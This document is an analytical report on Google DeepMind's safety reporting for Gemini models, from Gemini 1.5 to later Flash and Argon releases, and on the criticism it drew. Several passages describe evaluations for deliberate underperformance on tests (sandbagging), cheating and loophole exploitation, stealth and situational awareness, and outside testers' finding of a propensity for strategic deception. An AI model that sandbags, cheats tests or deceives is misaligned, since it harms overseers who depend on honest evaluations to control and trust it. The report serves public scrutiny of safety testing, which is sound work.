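Google releases several smaller Flash models for each flagship and does not test each one in full. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* relied on the Gemini 3 Pro report on the grounds that Flash was less capable. Under the Frontier Safety Framework as Google now applies it, a new frontier model gets a full assessment first, and later versions get another only if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better.

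By 2026 this had produced chains of documents. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) refers readers to the card for 3.6 Flash for the training data, safety policies and evaluation methods, but it has its own table of results for severe risks and a link to a separate FSF report. Google published the card on 13 August, the model's release date according to Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.7 Flash*. A year earlier Google had not given its Flash models to outside testers, but now a Flash model had reached the alert thresholds for both CBRN and cybersecurity. It did not reach any of the CCLs.

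Three weeks later, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* reused the verdict on 3.7 because Google had found no meaningful new capabilities in the newer model. Google had reasoned the same way in May 2025, when it reused the March model's results.

Google still reports everyday safety scores relative to an earlier model, and that baseline now changes with almost every release. Gemini 3.7 Flash's text violation rate was 1.17 percentage points higher than 3.6 Flash's. For tone, the column heading gives 3.6 Flash as the baseline, but a footnote gives Gemini 3 Flash. Google also keeps improving the tests, so readers cannot follow the trend by adding up the changes from one model card to the next.

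The list of risks in the FSF changed again in April 2026, when version 3.1 grouped CBRN, cybersecurity and manipulation together as misuse and combined machine-learning research with misalignment. Google DeepMind also introduced tracked capability levels, a second kind of threshold alongside the CCLs. For CBRN, these levels concern significant rather than severe harm. The GovAI review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, found this distinction unclear.

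### Gemini 4 Argon

Google announced its next flagship, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September 2026. According to *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026), the first users were a group of trusted cyber defenders, who received it without the usual guardrails. Google opened the model to everyone on 13 October (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). The current model card has the same date, as does *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), a Google blog post that outlines the company's approach to the model's safety and security. The general public therefore did not have to wait for safety information as it had with Gemini 2.5 Pro, although the defenders had the model about two weeks before the post appeared.

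Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) devotes all of its more than ninety pages to safety and security. It has a section each on external testing for CBRN, cybersecurity and manipulation, and about eleven pages on assessing manipulation against its CCL. Google also reports on elicitation and on how well its safeguards withstand jailbreaks. The 1.5 report had no separate test for AI research and development. In the 2026 report, Google found no significant acceleration of this process as a whole, though AI was automating some parts with humans still involved.

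In its CBRN assessment, Google DeepMind also considered whether the model recognises tests and deliberately underperforms on them. A separate alignment assessment covers cheating, exploiting loopholes in a task, and overreach.

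## How critics used the Gemini 1.5 report, and how far the comparison holds

The first critics of Gemini 2.5 Pro did not mention the Gemini 1.5 report. In launch week, *Google breaks its promises*, an issue of the AI policy newsletter Transformer, called the release "one of the most irresponsible in recent memory". It cited the White House and Seoul pledges and compared Google with other companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and even Meta published safety documents with their models, whereas Google's announcement did not contain the word "safety". OpenAI and Anthropic had recently warned that their models were close to being able to help people make biological weapons. Google was advertising its model as better than theirs, and nobody outside the company could tell whether it carried the same risk.

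The 1.5 report became part of the debate in April, when critics asked how long it had been since Google published results on dangerous capabilities. According to Dataconomy, Thomas Woodside traced the last ones to June 2024, for a model that Google had announced that February. Google's own list of model cards supports this, apart from the exact month. But the claim was out of date within two weeks, because Google added results to the 2.5 Pro card in late April. *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by the activist group PauseAI, dates the update to April 28. Google also included scores for Gemini 2.0 Pro, which never had its own card, so the update filled part of the gap after the fact.

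### Lateness and the "experimental" label

Google gave two answers to the charge that it had published too late. On 2 April a spokesperson told Nolan and Kahn that the company had run internal development and assurance evaluations before the release and that documents were "forthcoming". According to PauseAI, Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch the next day that there was no card because the company considered the model an "experimental" release.

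Testing before release would satisfy Google's promise in Seoul to assess risks before deployment, but it would not help users who couldn't see the results. The "experimental" label is also a weak excuse, because anyone could use the model for free from 25 March. Google did not improve the model before documenting it, either. The benchmark scores in the April card for "2.5 Pro Preview" come from the experimental version of 25 March, and Google explains in a footnote to the May card that the two names refer to the same model. In February 2024, Google offered Gemini 1.5 Pro to a narrower group, as a "research release", and still published a technical report that month, though it contained little about safety.

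Nolan (2025) reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* that 60 British lawmakers asked Google in August 2025 to define deployment as the point when a model becomes publicly accessible. They also wanted a set timetable for publishing safety evaluations. By that definition, Google deployed Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March, regardless of how it labelled the release.

Gemini 1.5 is a poor example of promptness, however. Google announced 1.5 Pro on 15 February 2024 and most likely published its results on dangerous capabilities on 14 May, 89 days later. For 2.5 Pro, in 2025, the wait from first release was 34 days. The two waits are almost the same if we count from when the general public could use each model, because Google opened 1.5 Pro as a public preview on 9 April 2024, 35 days before the results appeared. The critics had good reason to object to the wait in 2025,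 but the 1.5 report does not show that Google used to be quicker.

### The "meager" card

Google's 16 April card did not satisfy critics. In *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, Kahn and Nolan (2025) quoted Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, who called the card "meager" and saw signs of "a race to the bottom on AI safety and transparency". Peter Wildeford, a co-founder of the policy institute IAPS, objected that outsiders could not verify whether Google was keeping its promises. IAPS's *Google’s latest AI model report lacks key safety details, experts say* presents his comments to TechCrunch as part of a wider concern about how AI companies disclose risks. Google said it was "inaccurate" to suggest that it had gone back on its commitments, and promised a fuller report once per model family.

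Critics also told TechCrunch that the card did not mention the Frontier Safety Framework. A copy dated 16 April and saved three days later does mention it, in a single bullet. That copy has seven numbered pages, but Kahn and Nolan counted six, so they may have seen a slightly different text, and it is unclear whether the first version left the framework out. This makes little difference to the complaint, because the bullet in the saved copy gives no results for the model.

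Bankston thought the results might be missing either because Google had not finished its safety tests or because it had adopted a policy of withholding results until it released a model to all users. The late April update counts against the second explanation, because 2.5 Pro was still a preview at the time.

The first explanation, that Google finished the tests after release, is harder to dismiss. In the April card, Google wrote that it had held evaluations and red teaming, including the FSF tests, "prior to release". The May version of the sentence omits that phrase. This may be ordinary editing, since the card by then covered a second version of the model. But Google also wrote in May that its tests of Gemini 2.0 had given it confidence that 2.5 was unlikely to reach any CCL. Its policy would have allowed it to release 2.5 Pro based on those older tests and complete the new ones later.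 The card has no dates for the tests. If Google did finish them after the launch, it learned only then that a model already in public use had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks.

Bankston also worried that the phrase "once per model family" could mean Google would stop publishing separate results for versions fine-tuned for particular purposes, such as coding, even though fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour markedly. Google's later practice has been mixed. In a May 2025 blog post, also titled *Gemini 2.5*, the company said it was taking extra time for frontier safety evaluations of Deep Think. This was worthwhile, because Deep Think reached an alert threshold that the standard model had not. For Gemini 3 Flash, however, Google DeepMind relied on the results for Gemini 3 Pro, a shortcut that is easier to defend for a less capable model than for a version specialised in hacking.

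### Who tested the model

In April 2025 Nolan and Kahn asked Google whether the British or American government institutes had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google did not answer, though it had given the British institute earlier Gemini models. The first model card did not mention outside testers, and the late April update mentioned them but did not name them. PauseAI called a protest for 30 June and expected more than 100 people, which would make it the group's largest.

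PauseAI accused Google of breaking two of the Seoul commitments. The first is to assess risks before deployment, and PauseAI claimed only that Google had violated its "spirit" by publishing late. That is fair, since the commitment sets no date for publication. The second is to explain "how, if at all," outsiders such as governments take part in assessing a model's risks. PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a background paper for the lawmakers' letter, calls this an explicit violation, because Google stayed silent even when reporters asked directly. This is the strongest part of the case, since Google could have kept the promise with one sentence.

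Google supplied that sentence on 29 August, five months after the model's release and after the lawmakers had accused it of "a troubling breach of trust". A spokesperson told Nolan that the company's models undergo checks by the UK AI Security Institute and other third parties, and that "Gemini 2.5 is no exception". The commitment has no deadline, so Google could say that it had kept its word. But the spokesperson did not say when the institute had tested the model, which version it had received or what it had found. The outside groups in Google's technical report tested the 6 May version. If the institute was one of them, its work began at least six weeks after the public got access. The lawmakers had asked for the names of all testers and the exact dates of their work, which would have shown whether and when the institute tested the model.

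The 1.5 report gives critics little support on the anonymity of Google's outside testers in 2025, because it did not name its testers either. It did summarise their findings, whereas Google did not publish such a summary for 2.5 Pro until June.

### The 1.5 report as a standard

Woodside's observation was about when Google had last published results, and readers can learn little from it about how good those results were. Most other critics measured Google against its pledges or its competitors. Few listed what a company should publish about each test. Without such a list, "as good as the 1.5 report" can mean anything from publishing some results to matching every test in it.

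Compared test by test, the May and June 2025 documents are better than the 1.5 report on most severe risks. For CBRN, the published reviews of the 1.5 report record little more than a finding of no concern. In the 2.5 card, Google defines each CCL, explains why it thinks the model has not reached it, and gives scores on outside benchmarks. For deceptive alignment, Google reports that the model solved 2 of 5 stealth tests and 2 of 11 situational awareness tests.

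The later documents also partly address Wildeford's objection. Google has released its medium-difficulty hacking challenges as open-source software and published the stealth and awareness tests in a paper, so outsiders can run both themselves. An appendix to the card says that Google's staff, with help from AI, checked records of the model's attempts for cheating and faulty tests, and found nothing they thought would invalidate the results. Outsiders still cannot check the CBRN assessment, because it depends on experts' judgements of answers that Google has not published.

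The 1.5 report is still stronger on self-proliferation and persuasion, which Google left out in 2025. Kahn and Nolan reported that OpenAI also removed persuasion from the risks it would assess before a release, in the same week that Google published its first 2.5 Pro card. Google has since brought persuasion back, but not self-proliferation as a separate category.

The 1.5 report also had gaps, and apparently left out the results of Google's internal red team. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, an article on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, includes Gemini 1.5 in a table of systems under a heading that says current industry practice falls short. It argues that companies should test a model before adding safeguards, to show how much harm would be possible if someone got round them, and again afterwards, to show how well they work. By June 2025, a critic who asked Google only to match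 the 1.5 report would have had few complaints left about severe risks, but one who applied the article's standard would have had questions about both reports.

### Higher scores for an old model

Google later gave Gemini 1.5 Pro higher scores on hacking challenges, which weakens some of the evidence in the 1.5 report. Google thought the gain probably came from better post-training, which refines a model after it has learned from large amounts of data, and better scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. It had also dropped five of the 81 easiest challenges because they required internet access. If a model solved the same number as before, this would raise its percentage by less than a tenth of its value, so it can hardly explain a large gain.

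If the scaffolding was responsible, the model already had the ability in 2024 and Google's tests failed to bring it out, so an attacker with better software could have used it. If the post-training was responsible, the original score may have been accurate for the model Google tested, but it became outdated when Google improved the model under the same name. Google does not say how much each contributed. Either way, a reader who relied on the 1.5 report would have underestimated what Gemini 1.5 Pro could later do.

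A low score is therefore reassuring only if the score, plus whatever better elicitation could later add, would still be below the level at which the model becomes dangerous. Readers of the 1.5 report had scores for some of the tests. They had no danger threshold, because Google had not yet published any CCLs. The first rough figure for the gain from elicitation came two months later, when Phuong said that a few weeks of deliberate effort had added about 30% to scores.

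A modest gain at each step of a long task can greatly increase the chance of completing it. In the simple model of the self-proliferation tests, which treats milestones as independent, raising the chance of passing each one from 56% to 70% would raise the chance of completing a ten-milestone task from about 0.3% to about 2.8%. Google has not published a newer self-proliferation score for 1.5 Pro, so nobody outside the company can say whether such a gain occurred.

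Even so, Google was probably right in 2024 to find no cause for concern about cyberattacks. A year later Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model, solved only 1 of the 13 hardest challenges in the same suite, and Google judged it to be below both cybersecurity CCLs. The older model is unlikely to have been more dangerous. But Google did not have this evidence when it published the 1.5 report, and the report's scores alone could not support a conclusion that firm. The same caution applies to Google's later scores, which will also look low if people find better ways to use the models.

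### Later assessments

Some later reviewers did use detailed criteria. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applies STREAM, a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks, to the reports on Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4. It counts all three among the most detailed of spring 2025 and finds that each contained useful details missing from the others. This is hard to reconcile with the view that Google had stopped disclosing, although that view was accurate in mid-April. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a July 2025 comparison of companies' tests, marks Google's results on AI research and development as highly detailed, with both human and AI baselines.

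The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, was less favourable about the company as a whole. That same month it ranked Google DeepMind below OpenAI in its AI Safety Index (Hardin, 2025, *Google DeepMind falls behind OpenAI in latest safety review*). The index also covers governance, current harms and plans for controlling much more powerful AI, so a company can publish a good model report and still score badly.

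Gemini 3 Pro drew new complaints in November 2025, even though Google published the safety results in the same month as the model. Mowshowitz had called Google's testing of 1.5 Pro "robust". In his review *Gemini 3*, he did not think the new model posed a severe risk either, but he found Google's report "highly frustrating to read" because it withheld so many numbers. Google referred to its outside testers only as "third party evaluator(s)" and published none of their reports. The report mentioned an outside laboratory trial of whether Gemini 2.5 helped people with practical work in biology or chemistry, but gave no results. Outside groups tested how often the model tried to manipulate people but not how well it succeeded, which Google considered more important.

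Mowshowitz's best example is the odds ratios of 3.44 and 3.57 in Google's study of manipulation. An odds ratio compares the odds of an outcome in two groups, here people who talked to the chatbot and people who read flashcards. A ratio of 3.57 would mean that about 3.5% of the chatbot users changed their minds if 1% of the flashcard readers did, but about 78% if half of the flashcard readers did. Google did not publish the starting rate, so readers cannot tell whether the chatbot persuaded a few people or most of them. The earlier paper on which Google based the study did include it.

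Google did disclose some unwelcome findings. It reported that outside testers had found "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances", and explained why it thought severe harm very unlikely. Mowshowitz also praised the company for treating manipulation as a major risk when other leading developers did not. But Google did not name the outside testers, so nobody could ask them whether its summary of their findings was fair.

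The most recent overall grades are in Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which a panel of seven experts reviewed evidence up to 3 June 2026. Google DeepMind came third of nine companies with a C, the same grade as six months earlier. It received a C+ for risk assessment, level with Anthropic and OpenAI, and a B- for information sharing, level with OpenAI and behind Anthropic's B+. The information-sharing grade is only a loose guide to the quality of Google's model reports, because it also covers lobbying on AI regulation, whether a company publishes the standing instructions it gives its models, and whether it answered the institute's survey. The grades do not cover Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon, which Google published four months after the institute stopped collecting evidence.
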